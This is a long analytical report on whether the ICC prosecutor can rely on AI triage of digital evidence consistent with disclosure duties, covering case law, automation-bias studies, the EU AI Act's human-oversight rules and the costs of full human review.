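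The two readings are easier to reconcile if Articles 54 and 67 impose different duties. Article 54(1)(a) would require the Prosecutor to look for exonerating evidence, and Article 67(2) would require the Prosecutor to disclose what the search found. This interpretation keeps the ordinary meaning of "believes" and doesn't reward an office for staying ignorant. Its weakness is that the duty to search would be only as strict as the judges' view of a proper investigation, and they might leave much of that to the Prosecutor.

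The Nuremberg Academy warns that burdensome disclosure obligations, and the fear of breaching them, can hamper investigations and lead to the loss of digital material. If investigators must search everything they hold, they may decline to copy a whole server that would take years to go through, and the evidence on it might then be lost to both sides. Tochilovsky, drawing on the experience of the Yugoslavia and Rwanda tribunals, recommends designing investigative procedures around the eventual disclosure duties. For a digital collection, this could mean recording who supplied each file and marking possible defence material on arrival, when the person handling it still knows the context.

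If a language model labels a recording "possible alibi" and no person opens it, there would still be no duty under the strictest form of the narrow reading, because a label isn't a belief held by the Prosecutor. But the Office would have a written warning in its own system, and it would be very difficult to persuade a judge that ignoring it was reasonable. That gives an office another reason to have a person look at whatever the software flags as possibly helpful to the defence.

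The Office also has to search more than once. Rule 79 requires the defence to give notice of an alibi, including where the accused claims to have been and which witnesses will support it. Before that notice, the wedding video may look like any other family film. Afterwards, the Office knows a place, a time and some names, so it can search everything again and can no longer plausibly claim that it didn't know what might help the accused.

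### What a failure to disclose cost in Lubanga

Lubanga led a militia in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, and his was the first case to go to trial at the ICC. During the investigation, the OTP collected many documents under Article 54(3)(e), which lets the Prosecutor promise confidentiality for material obtained solely to generate new evidence. The United Nations was the main supplier. More than 200 of the documents were potentially exonerating or important to the defence, but the suppliers would not agree to their disclosure, and the prosecution would not let the judges see them either.

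On 13 June 2008, ten days before the trial was due to begin, the Trial Chamber stayed the case, halting it indefinitely. It considered a fair trial impossible if the defence could not have the documents and the judges could not assess them. It later ordered Lubanga's release. The Appeals Chamber upheld the stay that October but reversed the release order, so he remained in custody. The Trial Chamber lifted the stay in November, after the suppliers had agreed to let the judges see the material. The trial opened in January 2009, and the judges convicted him in 2012.

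The stay in Lubanga shows that judges will stop a major trial over disclosure, but the prosecution there knew which documents it had and roughly why they mattered, and it could tell the judges how many there were. When AI triage leaves exonerating evidence unread, nobody has a list of it, and the judges and the defence may not realise that anything is missing. The remedy would probably differ too. In Lubanga, the suppliers of the documents refused permission to disclose them, whereas judges can usually tell an office with unread files to search them, as in Kenyatta.

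That makes a stay less likely but the problem no less serious. The January 2015 filing in Ruto and Sang refers to a review of the prosecution's case file and changes to its internal disclosure procedures, which help only if somebody discovers the failure during the trial. If the file comes to light after a conviction, the convicted person may already have spent years in prison. Article 84 of the Statute allows them to seek revision of the judgment on the basis of new evidence, but the evidence must be important enough that it would probably have changed the verdict.

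### How England and Wales deals with volume

England and Wales has faced the same question in ordinary criminal cases, particularly large frauds, and has answered it more directly. Its main statute, the Criminal Procedure and Investigations Act 1996, originally based the first stage of disclosure on what might undermine the case "in the prosecutor's opinion", a subjective test much like the one in Article 67(2). Parliament replaced this in 2003. The test is now whether material might reasonably be considered capable of undermining the prosecution's case or helping the accused. Under the Act's code of practice, investigators must also pursue all reasonable lines of inquiry, whether these point towards or away from the suspect.

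In R v R (2015), the Court of Appeal applied these duties to a tax fraud case in which investigators had seized several terabytes of data. The trial judge had stayed the prosecution after years of trouble over disclosure, but the Court of Appeal reversed that decision. It held that the law doesn't require the prosecution to do the impossible, such as reading and listing every item it has seized, and that the prosecution may use search terms and sampling.

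The permission was conditional on the prosecution taking the lead, explaining its approach to the defence early and inviting a response, while the trial judge kept firm control of the process. The Attorney General's disclosure guidelines similarly allow investigators to search and sample digital material without examining all of it, but investigators are expected to record their method. In large cases, prosecutors set out that method for the defence and the court in a disclosure management document. The defence can then object if, for example, a search for "payment" would miss a nickname its client used for money.

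Jonathan Fisher KC reviewed the system for the government in *Disclosure in the Digital Age* (2025). He recommended keeping the basic framework and rejected handing the defence everything. He proposed an intensive regime for the heaviest cases, with earlier involvement by judges, and a cross-agency protocol on using AI to analyse and disclose material. His recommendations did not themselves change investigators' duties. It is uncertain how many the government has since put into effect, so R v R and the guidelines remain the firmer authority for partial review.

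The English position is good evidence that a legal system can be fair without full review, but weaker evidence that AI triage is good enough. A model's ranking is harder for a defence lawyer to read and criticise than a list of search terms. Most English investigators also work mainly in one language, while the ICC's searches depend on transcripts and translations that may have lost the crucial word. Finally, the English method relies on a defence team that can challenge the search, whereas ICC staff may sort material for years before there is a suspect or a defence lawyer.

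ICC judges can't apply the English rule directly. Rule 63 bars them from applying national laws of evidence except through Article 21, which allows general principles drawn from national legal systems to fill gaps. Rule 81 is another obstacle because it exempts a party's internal reports and memoranda from disclosure, and the OTP might argue that this covers its search terms, cut-offs and test results. If that argument succeeded, the Office could read selectively without disclosing how it searched, and that openness is what makes selective reading tolerable in England.

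### What the Court has adopted on AI selection

The Statute and the rules on disclosure contain nothing specific about software that selects evidence. There also appears to be no public ICC decision on whether the Prosecutor may rely on such a selection. The lack of a public decision is only weak evidence that the issue has never come up, because the work of the Pre-Trial Chambers is mostly confidential, according to the Court's proposed budget for 2026 (International Criminal Court, 2025).

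The OTP's publications describe the tools more than the safeguards. *The Use of AI at the ICC*, by McIntyre and Vialle, quotes the Office's annual report of December 2022, which described using automated transcription and translation for "the rapid filtration of incoming information". Staff could then concentrate on the "most probative and relevant" material. This partly resolves the ambiguity in the Prosecutor's statement about streamlining manual review. At least at the planning stage, the Office wanted to use software so that people would not have to read everything that arrived.

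McIntyre and Vialle, writing in October 2023, found no indication that the Office had considered a regulatory framework for these tools. Their main worry was that companies had built them with data taken in breach of privacy rights. They suggest that the defence might use Article 69(7), which allows judges to exclude evidence obtained by violating human rights. Whatever its merits, that argument could only keep out evidence the prosecution wanted to use, so it would not help a defendant if the software had missed evidence of an alibi.

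People did some of the first sorting in that period. Citing the OTP's 2023 annual report, Kuczyńska (2024) writes in *The ICC enters into the future* that OTPLink received 100 to 150 submissions a day and that "dedicated teams" classified them. The teams put 92% of them under general communications. This account doesn't show whether the teams opened every file or only read the covering messages, or whether the practice continued the following year, when the portal received about 205 submissions a day. Kuczyńska asks whether the technological revolution has happened only within the OTP, while the judges keep to older rules and habits.

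On 3 December 2025 the OTP issued a policy on cyber-enabled crimes, which are crimes under the Statute committed or assisted by digital means. The summary by ASIL, the American Society of International Law, mentions that AI can facilitate crimes and complicate responsibility for them, and describes a commitment to strengthen the Office's technical capacity to handle digital evidence. Digital Watch's *International Criminal Court (ICC) issues policy on cyber-enabled crimes* adds that the policy treats the Statute as technology-neutral. Neither summary mentions a standard for using AI to select evidence. If technology neutrality also applies to the Office's own tools, the Prosecutor has the same duties whether a person or a program sorts the evidence, and overlooking an alibi is no more excusable when a model makes the mistake.

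The strategic plan for 2026 to 2029, the first that all the Court's organs have drawn up together, includes using AI to process evidence faster. The 2026 budget proposal also reports that the prosecution is relying more on documents and digital evidence to reduce live testimony and shorten trials. This makes sorting the files more important, because a case built on them depends more heavily on which ones someone found. However, the strategic plan sets goals, and a defendant couldn't enforce it the way he or she can invoke Rule 77.

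The Court could set a standard without a new treaty. Amending the Rules requires a two-thirds majority of the Court's member states, which would probably take a long time. The judges can adopt Regulations of the Court by an absolute majority after consulting the Prosecutor, but these cover only the Court's routine functioning. A trial chamber could act sooner in a single case. Article 64 lets it adopt the procedures needed for a fair and expeditious trial, and Rule 84 lets it order further disclosure with strict time limits.

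The Prosecutor could also raise the question. Article 67(2) requires the Court to decide how the paragraph applies "in case of doubt", and Rule 83 allows the Prosecutor to seek a ruling. Lawyers would normally use this procedure for a particular document, but doubt about whether a search was adequate is arguably doubt about the same duty. But a Rule 83 hearing takes place without the defence, so the judges would hear about the software only from the Prosecutor's office, which chose it.

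## When does a human check catch the machine's mistakes?

A person can correct the software only on items they see, and usually only if they open the original instead of relying on the software's account of it. In one recent experiment, law students who could compare a language model's answers with the source documents caught most of its errors. In another, very experienced radiologists misjudged more than half of the scans for which a supposed AI system suggested a wrong rating. Neither result applies to relevant items the software left out.

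### Wrong inclusions and wrong exclusions

In the earlier example, the software selected 100 of 1,000 items, including 45 of the 50 relevant ones. A careful reviewer can reject all 55 wrong inclusions but doesn't know about the five wrong exclusions, which are the relevant items the software missed. A perfect review of the selected set therefore raises precision from 45% to 100% but leaves recall at 90%.

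Recall falls when a reviewer mistakenly rejects relevant items. If the reviewer rejects five of the 45 relevant items the software selected, the investigation keeps 40 out of 50, or 80%. Final recall is the software's recall multiplied by the share of relevant selected items that the reviewer keeps (here 0.9 × 40/45 = 0.8), so it can never exceed the software's recall. The reviewers' rejections lowered recall this way in the opioid test. A second reviewer might recover some of the items the first one rejected, but also wouldn't see the relevant items that the software didn't select.

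Selected items sometimes point to missing ones. A message may reply to a voice note that isn't in the selection, or a 20-minute recording may have only three minutes of transcript. A reviewer with full access and enough time can follow these leads, but will find only items linked to what the software has already found. A video that gives a suspect an alibi, such as one from a wedding in another town, may have no such link.

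People also tend to judge a tool by the errors they can see. For *Towards User-Centred Design of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Law Enforcement*, Nowack, Alrajeh and colleagues (2025) interviewed twelve criminal investigators at a UK agency, and the researchers' notes record a complaint that existing tools produce "a lot of false positives". For *Designing Multi-Robot Ground Video Sensemaking with Public Safety Professionals*, Zhou, Park and colleagues (2026) had nine professionals try an AI system for reviewing video from patrol robots, and they too worried about false alarms. An office could respond to such complaints with a stricter cut-off. If the software then selects 60 items, 40 of them relevant, wrong inclusions fall from 55 to 20 and reviewers find the tool much improved, but missed items double from five to ten.

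The same asymmetry exists within a single long item. If a summary of a two-hour intercepted call contains an invented threat, a reviewer can check the cited minute and find that nobody made it. If the summary omits an order to spare civilians, nothing prompts the reviewer to look for it, and they would have to listen to the rest of the call to find it.

Rules about who makes the final decision don't solve this. In a May 2025 *Position Paper*, a working group of the ICC Bar Association, which represents lawyers who practise before the Court, argued that AI must assist human decision-makers and "not substitute them", with prosecutors, judges and counsel keeping the ultimate decisions. An office could follow that rule for all 100 selected items while the software alone determines what happens to the other 900. The working group also asked for disclosure of the algorithms behind evidence selection,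 which would at least make the selection open to challenge.

### Three checks on a selected item

Someone needs to establish whether the software described each selected item correctly, whether the item is genuine, and whether it matters to the case. These checks are separate because a fabricated video may have an accurate transcript, and even a genuine video with an accurate transcript may concern a different village.

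To check the machine's description, a reviewer has to open the original. For speech, someone who knows the language has to listen to the recording, because comparing a translation with the machine transcript shows only whether the two match. For video, the reviewer has to play the footage before and after the frame that triggered the label. This lets the reviewer catch unsupported events, like those in Mustafa and Husain's test on police footage, that can't be caught by reading the label alone.

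Links to the source speed up this check but don't complete it. Palmieri and colleagues describe an open-source intelligence system whose citations were 96% accurate and whose facts were 92% accurate. They point out that accurate citations don't guarantee that a model has framed its material fairly. A summary of a militia's messages could cite every threat correctly but omit that the commander withdrew one an hour later.

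A reviewer needs an item's history as well as its content to judge whether it is genuine. According to *Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof* (Dashti, 2026), that history may include who recorded the item, where it first appeared, how investigators downloaded it, whether an original file exists, and who has had access to it since. The reviewer then compares the content with independent information such as satellite images, weather data and witness accounts. Few videos from a war will have a complete history, since messaging apps strip metadata and people repost clips without their context. Dashti warns that a court demanding perfect provenance would risk excluding too much genuine evidence.

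Technical aids can't prove on their own that footage is genuine. A matching hash shows that a file hasn't changed since investigators collected it, but a wholly AI-generated video can also have a perfect record from the moment of upload. A content credential, a digital label recording a file's origin and edits, doesn't prove that the event happened as shown, and footage from an ordinary phone may not have one. Software that detects synthetic media gives only probabilities, and it can flag genuine footage that has been compressed or resized. If an office used such software to filter incoming files, it would exclude any genuine footage that was wrongly flagged.

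Expertise is not a dependable way to catch a machine's mistakes. Palmieri and colleagues cite an experiment in which professional threat hunters, who look for signs of cyberattacks, were as likely to accept AI-generated fake reports as real ones. The experiment had only ten participants and used text about computer security, so it is weak evidence about war footage. It does suggest that when a claim sounds right to a specialist, that is little proof that it is true.

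Anyone can now claim that genuine footage is fake. Dashti proposes that the party offering an item first make a basic case for its authenticity and origin. An opponent who wants closer scrutiny would then have to give a specific reason, but would not have to prove the item false. The judges would order whatever further examination is proportionate. A prosecutor can meet the first requirement much more easily if someone wrote down the item's history when it arrived.

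An item's relevance depends on the rest of the case, so the reviewer needs to know the suspected crimes, the timeline, related items and any account the suspect has given. To interpret a message such as "take care of them", the reviewer also needs the surrounding messages and whatever is known about what happened next. A reviewer who has read only the prosecution's theory may be just as likely as the software to mark an order to release prisoners as irrelevant.

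Checking an item's description, authenticity and relevance often takes different people: a speaker of the language, a forensic analyst and someone who knows the case. If the record has a single box marked "reviewed", readers may not realize that only one of them has checked the item. A separate entry for each check would prevent this. An office could also save expensive forensic work for the items that matter, as long as nobody later mistakes an unchecked item for an authenticated one.

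### How often do people accept a wrong answer?

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Some of the clearest measurements come from medicine. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms with suggestions from what was supposedly an AI system. The researchers deliberately made 12 of the suggestions wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80% of the scans correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82% and 46%.

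These professionals were working on familiar material and could see the original image, but their expertise and access to the original were not enough to catch the machine's mistakes. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which may have encouraged trust. An investigator who has seen a transcription tool do well on clear speech in one language might trust it too much on a noisy recording in another language.

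One possible remedy is to have people record their own judgement before they see the machine's. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato and colleagues, 2022) compared the two orders with 19 veterinary radiologists reading X-rays. Those who gave a provisional answer first were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong, and the extra step did not make them slower. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested this and two other ways of making people think before accepting advice, with 199 people making decisions about food. The measures reduced reliance on wrong advice, but participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that worked best.

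Neither task resembles evidence review, though the veterinary study did use professionals. Answering first seems to weaken the software's influence whether it is right or wrong, so it should help most where the software is often wrong and could do harm where it is usually right. Even if the office hides every score and label, a reviewer working through the selected set knows that the software chose these items, which hints that they matter. Mixing some unselected items into the queue would weaken that hint.

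*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment much closer to evidence review. In it, 66 law students checked whether debt-collection cases from a Los Angeles court met seven legal requirements. The files averaged about 55 pages. After 80 minutes of training, each student reviewed 12 cases, with at most ten minutes per case. The researchers randomly assigned the students either to work alone or to see a language model's recommendation on each requirement, with quotations they could check in the original file. The comparison uses 204 case reviews from each group.

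The table covers the five requirements that at least one case failed. The numbers of defects found come from the published recall rates.

| Requirement | Correct: students alone | Correct: model alone | Correct: students with model | Defects found alone | Defects found with model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last payment date and time limit | 78% | 87% | 88% | 29 of 32 | 31 of 32 |
| Debtor's address | 85% | 89% | 92% | 13 of 19 | 12 of 19 |
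| Request matches the complaint | 90% | 93% | 91% | 11 of 18 | 17 of 18 |
| Balance owed | 86% | 94% | 95% | 11 of 14 | 12 of 14 |
| Ownership of the debt | 88% | 92% | 93% | 3 of 6 | 3 of 6 |

Averaged over all seven requirements, students working alone were right 88% of the time, the model alone 93%, and students with the model 94%. Most of the gain in accuracy therefore came from the model, and the small further improvement from adding a person was not statistically significant. Students also worked about a quarter faster with the model. They caught most of its mistakes, but accepted some wrong recommendations in cases that people working alone had judged correctly.

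The gain in defects found is less certain than the gain in overall accuracy. Students with the model found 75 of the 89 defects, compared with 67 for students alone, but six of the extra eight came from a single requirement. The rules of the experiment may also have favoured the faster group. When the ten minutes ran out, the website marked every unfinished requirement as satisfied, so a slow reviewer would miss any defects in them.

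The experiment resembled AI triage in some ways, because the model retrieved only four or ten pages of a file for each question. But a student who doubted the result had about 55 pages to look through, whereas an OTP investigator might have 4.3 million items. The participants were also new to the task, used an explicit checklist, and worked with a model that was right 87% to 98% of the time, depending on the requirement. The experiment is good evidence for giving reviewers precise links to the source, but it can't reliably predict how many errors they would catch from a tool that gets a third of the words wrong.

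How a tool presents its answer matters. Worledge and colleagues cite an experiment with 206 law students in which AI highlighting of legal complaints cut the time needed by 30% with no measured loss of quality, while AI summaries alone improved neither speed nor quality. They also cite research in which free-form explanations made people more likely to accept wrong recommendations, while explanations that let people check the evidence could reduce this effect. In the opioid test, Redgrave's expert changed his mind after reading the model's reasons. He may have been correcting his own mistakes, but the reasons may also have misled him on some documents. The professionals Zhou and colleagues studied reported more confidence when they had a language model's explanations, but interviews can't show whether that confidence was justified.

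Researchers have done little of this testing on tools for investigating publicly available material. Palmieri and colleagues surveyed the research and found proposals for human oversight in five of nine areas of use, but no area in which it had been fully tested. They found no tests of oversight for agentic systems, which choose and run their own searches. On current evidence, they consider it most defensible for language models to support collection and triage while analysts remain responsible for verification. This arrangement lets analysts catch material that the software wrongly includes, but leaves decisions about what to exclude largely to the software.

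### What makes a check more than a signature

An office can record that a person approved every item even if that person had no real chance to disagree. Staff at the Los Angeles court must verify more than a dozen requirements in each debt case, and they spend an average of four minutes on it. The court had rejected none of the 92 cases in a sample, although Worledge and colleagues found six with defects that should have prevented judgment. Lack of time probably explains much of this, but automation bias doesn't, because the review was manual.

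Six conditions seem necessary for a meaningful check. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, on human oversight of systems the Act classes as high-risk, covers some of them.

| Condition | What it means in evidence review | Article 14 |
|---|---|---|
| Access to originals | The reviewer can open the complete source file | Not mentioned |
| Competence | The reviewer knows the language, the conflict and the tool | Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits and interpret its output |
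| Time | The reviewer can play the recording, not just skim its transcript | Not mentioned |
| Authority to overrule | The reviewer can change a label or reject a result | Overseers must be able to disregard, override or reverse the output, and to stop the system |
| Knowledge of error rates | The reviewer has tested figures for this language and type of material | Covers "capacities and limitations" in general |
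| Record of disagreements | The office keeps what the reviewer changed, and why | Not mentioned |

Article 14 of the EU AI Act applies mainly to suppliers. The current text, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires them to design high-risk systems that people can oversee effectively, though it lets them leave some measures to the user. A system could meet this standard even if the staff who use it are too busy to check its output properly. Article 26 also requires users to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

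The Act also explicitly names automation bias, and Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) examine the legal implications of that choice in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*. Suppliers must enable overseers to "remain aware" that they may rely too heavily on the output. Awareness alone is probably a weak remedy, since a reviewer can know that a tool makes mistakes and still miss one. It is also not settled how to show that oversight works. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes defining a clear standard for "effective" oversight as a continuing challenge.

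An office could better judge how many errors its reviewers catch by comparing a tool's tested error rate with a record of how often reviewers disagree with it. Suppose a test shows that the tool mislabels 100 of every 1,000 selected items, and the record shows that reviewers change 30 labels per 1,000. Even if every change is correct, the reviewers are catching only 30% of the errors. Without the test, the office could not rule out that the tool is 97% accurate and the reviewers catch every error. These figures cover only the selected items, because no one has reviewed the rest.

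One investigator interviewed by Nowack and colleagues wanted a tool to flag uncertain results, and another preferred a slower tool if it was more accurate. A confidence score can direct a reviewer to doubtful items, but it comes from the same model that produced the results, so it may also be wrong. It can't replace a tested error rate, and it doesn't help with a file that produced no text to score.

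### Where the EU AI Act applies, and from when

The Act lists five high-risk uses of AI in law enforcement: assessing a person's risk of becoming a victim of crime, detecting lies, evaluating the reliability of evidence, assessing a person's risk of offending or reoffending, and profiling people during the detection, investigation or prosecution of crimes. Adding a human reviewer does not take a system off this list.

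Whether AI triage falls under any of these depends largely on what "reliability of evidence" means. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) would include tools that check whether a video is a deepfake or whether a witness's account is consistent. They would exclude search, document clustering, duplicate detection, translation and transcription. They would also exclude, under this heading, a tool very close to AI triage, which helps police screen child sexual abuse images by "filtering or preselecting large volumes of incoming material". Article 14 would therefore cover a tool that tests whether a selected video is authentic, but probably not the tools that determine whether anyone sees the video.

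According to the draft, the listed uses primarily concern systems that authorities apply directly to people or that can materially influence decisions. A bad transcript that hides an alibi could influence a decision to charge someone as much as a false deepfake alert could, so the distinction seems hard to defend for evidence review. The draft limits this distinction somewhat, because the European Commission would assess several tools as one system if a supplier combines them and their joint output materially influences an individual decision. A review platform that also scored witnesses' credibility might then count as high-risk as a whole.

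Face matching may fall under a separate rule. If software identifies people at a distance by comparing their faces with a database, Article 14 requires two competent people to verify each match separately before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can waive this requirement for law enforcement where it considers it disproportionate. Even where the rule applies, it guards only against false matches, because if the software fails to recognise a suspect under a helmet, there is no match to verify.

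The Act applies to police and prosecutors in EU member states, including their war-crimes units. The draft also names Eurojust, the EU agency that helps national prosecutors work together. Units outside the EU, such as those in the United Kingdom, follow their national law.

The Act almost certainly doesn't bind the ICC, which is based in the Netherlands but is an international organisation with its own treaty and legal immunities. The Act also exempts international organisations that use AI in law-enforcement or judicial cooperation with the EU or its member states, provided they adequately safeguard people's rights. UN investigative bodies are probably in a similar position.

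The high-risk rules for law enforcement apply from 2 December 2027, sixteen months later than planned, according to William Fry's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines on Classification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026). Systems already in use may have longer to comply under the Act's transitional provisions. The guidelines are not binding, and the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded (2026) reported that the final version was due by the end of 2026, so the distinction between searching evidence and evaluating it could still change.

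The OTP could adopt the duties in Article 14 voluntarily, through an internal policy or its contracts with suppliers. Companies that sell authenticity tools to EU police will have to build in the oversight functions anyway. For search and ranking software, the OTP would probably have to write its own requirements, including a way to check what the software leaves out.

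## What would it take for people to review everything, and what would they still miss?

Looking once at every item in the OTP's review system would cost between 1.5% and 46% of the Office's yearly budget, depending on how long each look lasts. The Office could probably manage a quick look if its member states paid for it, but people who look quickly miss things. Even in careful tests of document review, people who read everything often overlooked a large share of the relevant material. Full review is much easier to justify for small parts of the evidence, such as a suspect's phone, than for the whole set.

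### The case for reading everything

The item that clears a suspect may not resemble anything the software was set up to find, and even very high recall doesn't help the suspect if the only proof of an alibi is among the items missed. One missing document may lead to a wrongful conviction, whereas it usually wouldn't decide a commercial lawsuit.

Reviewing material widely also turns up things that nobody thought to look for. Someone who watches hours of footage from one town starts to recognise voices and vehicles, and may notice that a commander has a nickname or that the same truck keeps stopping at a school. Software can search the whole collection for the nickname or the truck only after someone has noticed it.

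The third argument is that a prosecutor who has to certify a review, as in Kenyatta, can honestly describe the content of files that staff have opened, but only the search method for the rest. This argument is weaker than it looks, because a certification based on ten seconds per file also gives little assurance.

Cellebrite sells tools for extracting and analysing data from phones, mostly to police. In its *The AI Advantage*, Stephen Taylor, who runs the company's investigations business, encourages investigators to "review the full dataset, not just what AI highlights". He also mentions cases in which the company's software cut review time to a couple of days, from the six to eight weeks it would have taken manually. It is hard to see how investigators could save that much time and still read everything, though his advice may be realistic for a single phone in an ordinary police case.

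Hasman, the OTP's head of e-discovery, takes the opposite view. He told Steinbrunner that with one million or five million records, "you simply need to use AI technologies to get through that." *Biases in machine learning models and big data analytics* (2021), an article on international criminal and humanitarian law, also starts from the premise that people can no longer keep up with the volume of information. Both are surely right that current staff can't review everything. Whether full review is impossible or only expensive depends on how many hours of reviewers' time it would take.

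### How much work would it be?

The table uses the reported 4.3 million items in RelativityOne. It assumes that a full-time reviewer works 1,600 hours a year (200 eight-hour days) and looks at each item once. The cost is for staff at the Court's P-2 grade, which includes associate analysts. The International Criminal Court (2024) put the standard cost of a P-2 post at €128,900 a year, including benefits, in its budget proposal for 2025. The Assembly of States Parties (2024), in which the Court's member states set its budget, approved €62.2 million and 353 permanent posts for the OTP for 2025.

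| Average time per item | Hours | Person-years | Staff cost | Share of the OTP's 2025 budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 11,900 | 7.5 | €1.0 million | 1.5% |
| 1 minute | 71,700 | 45 | €5.8 million | 9.3% |
| 2 minutes | 143,300 | 90 | €11.5 million | 18.6% |
| 5 minutes | 358,300 | 224 | €28.9 million | 46.4% |

Ten seconds may be enough to review a photograph or a short text message, but two minutes is more realistic for a document. The team in the opioid test spent 1,123 hours, which is just under two minutes per document if it read all 34,409 that its software selected. Material that ends up in court may take longer. The International Criminal Court (2025) reported adding 8,054 items of evidence, totalling 75,426 pages, to its courtroom system in 2024. The average item was about nine pages, which would take nearly five minutes to read at 30 seconds a page, although the parties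 had presumably picked out their more substantial documents.

A real review on a similar scale cost even more. *Document Categorization in Legal Electronic Discovery* (Roitblat, Kershaw and Oot, 2010) describes how the US phone company Verizon answered a government request for documents about its purchase of a rival, MCI. About 225 lawyers spent about four months reviewing 1.6 million documents, at a cost of $13.6 million, or $8.50 per document. At that price, 4.3 million items would cost about $37 million. The price included checking for confidential legal advice as well as relevance, and American lawyers are expensive. But the review shows that people can get through a collection of roughly this size if a client is willing to pay.

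Video is harder to speed up. Hasman's two and a half years of footage from Iraq, apparently UN material, would take about 21,900 hours to watch once at normal speed. That is 14 person-years, or €1.8 million at the same staff cost. Playing the footage at double speed would halve the time but make speech much harder to follow. If a fifth of the footage contained speech worth transcribing, and a person needed five hours to transcribe each hour of it, transcription would take about another 21,900 hours.

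A proper review would also need translators and a second reader. The next table adds both to the one-minute reading. The shares and times are assumptions. Specialist work is priced at €160,100 a year, the rate for P-3, the grade at which the Office employs translators.

| Step | Assumption | Person-years | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| First reading | Every item, one minute | 45 | €5.8 million |
| Independent second reading | Every item, one minute | 45 | €5.8 million |
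| Settling disagreements | 10% of items, two minutes | 9 | €1.4 million |
| Translation | 10% of items, ten minutes | 45 | €7.2 million |
| Total, before rounding | | 143 | €20.2 million |

The total is about a third of the OTP's budget for 2025. The translation line alone is nearly nine times the €809,200 that the Office requested that year for freelance linguists and outside language companies, though it also has its own language staff. The International Criminal Court asked for a further €192,200 for freelancers in 2026 and described demand for language support as very high. A shortage of qualified reviewers may also be a limit. The Registry, which runs the Court's administration, worked in 17 languages of the affected countries in 2024, including Fur, Zaghawa and Tamasheq. Probably few people read Zaghawa, can pass a security check and are willing to review evidence of atrocities every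 day.

The Court's member states have so far been unwilling to pay for much smaller increases. In a corrected proposal issued in November 2024, the International Criminal Court (2024) requested €69.9 million for the OTP in 2025. The states approved €7.7 million less, and the amount they cut would have paid for the single one-minute reading. They also agreed to additional temporary positions but did not fund many of them. Without new money, existing staff would have to give up other work to supply the 45 person-years, which is equal to a year's work from 40% of the Office's 113 permanent posts at the two lowest professional grades.

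But most of this is a backlog the Office would have to clear only once. Spread over four years, the one-minute reading would take 11 people and about €1.4 million a year, or 2.3% of the 2025 budget. New files would need additional people. The files that arrived through OTPLink in the year to October 2024 would keep four people busy at one minute each. By early July 2025 the Office had already received over 50,000 communications about alleged crimes, almost as many as in the whole of 2024. If files increased at the same rate, they would need eight people.

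The number of items also varies widely between investigations. If the 4.3 million items were spread evenly over twelve situations, each would have about 358,000, and two people could spend a minute on each item and finish in less than two years. Ukraine surely has far more than the average, so some of the others must have fewer. Reviewing every item may therefore be realistic for a small or older investigation, even if it isn't for a current war.

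So volume alone doesn't rule out full review, but a budget close to the present one wouldn't cover a careful full review with translation and a second reader. None of these figures includes recruitment, supervision or software, and the calendar time required is a separate drawback.

### The effect on reviewers

Full review would require people to watch a great deal of killing and torture. Some of the best evidence about the effects comes from journalists. In *Witnessing Images of Extreme Violence* (2014), Feinstein, Audet and Waknine surveyed 116 journalists who worked with footage sent in by the public. Those who saw violent images more often reported more symptoms of anxiety, depression and post-traumatic stress, and drank more alcohol. Frequency predicted distress better than the length of each exposure. They surveyed each journalist only once, so the results can't prove that the images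 caused the symptoms, but that is the most obvious explanation.

If this also applies to investigators, an office should give reviewers days without violent material, not just shorter sessions. If that left each reviewer only 800 of their 1,600 hours a year for such footage, the Iraq video would need 27 full-time reviewers for a year instead of 14, though they could do other work in the remaining time.

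*Safer Viewing* (Baker, Stover and colleagues, 2020), a study of people who investigate human rights abuses through online material, describes ways they lessen the impact, such as shrinking the picture and turning off the sound. But a reviewer who turns off the sound may miss the one sentence that helps the defence. One person could watch the video silently while another listens without the picture, but this takes twice the staff time, and neither would connect what someone said with what happened on screen.

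Dubberley, Griffin and Bal found in *Making Secondary Trauma a Primary Issue* (2015) that violent footage was more distressing for people who handle it at work when they came across it unexpectedly. An office that has people review everything can still use software to label graphic content, then use the labels to warn reviewers and plan their week. A wrong label could leave a reviewer unprepared for what they see, but it would not hide evidence.

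Police already use such labels to reduce what people see. Jarod Abshire, a lieutenant in a Louisiana sheriff's office, told Cellebrite that automatic classification lets his unit do the necessary review without exposing staff to every image or video. His example was child sexual abuse material, where possessing the images is itself a crime and investigators may not need to study each one. In a war-crimes case, however, the background of a terrible image may contain a unit badge or a street sign, or show that the suspect was not among the people present.

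AI triage also exposes reviewers to violence. If it ranks violent material first, they see more violence per hour than they would in full review, since most of a large collection will show empty streets and families. Full review still exposes staff to more violence in total, because someone also has to watch whatever the software would have left out. Removing exact duplicates first would spare people from watching the same footage of a killing several times.

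### Do people who read everything find everything?

The case for full review depends on people recognising relevant items when they see them, which researchers have long doubted. In *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Measurement of Retrieval Effectiveness* (2000), Voorhees had professional assessors judge the same documents separately. Typically, two assessors agreed on only 42% to 49% of the documents that at least one of them judged relevant. She concluded that 65% recall at 65% precision was a practical upper limit for a search system, because one person's judgments matched another's only at about that level.

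The Verizon review gave lawyers similar reason for doubt. Roitblat and his co-authors had two new teams re-review a sample of 5,000 documents. Each team marked as relevant only about half of the documents the original lawyers had selected, along with many they had rejected. The results show that a different group of competent people would have handed over a very different set of documents, though they don't show who was right.

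The study that lawyers cite most often, Grossman and Cormack's *Technology-Assisted Review in E-Discovery* (2011), came a year later. It reanalysed results from a US government evaluation programme that used emails from the bankrupt energy company Enron, and compared technology-assisted review with manual review on five requests for documents.

| Average over five requests | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
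| Technology-assisted review | 76.7% | 84.7% |
| Manual review | 59.3% | 31.7% |

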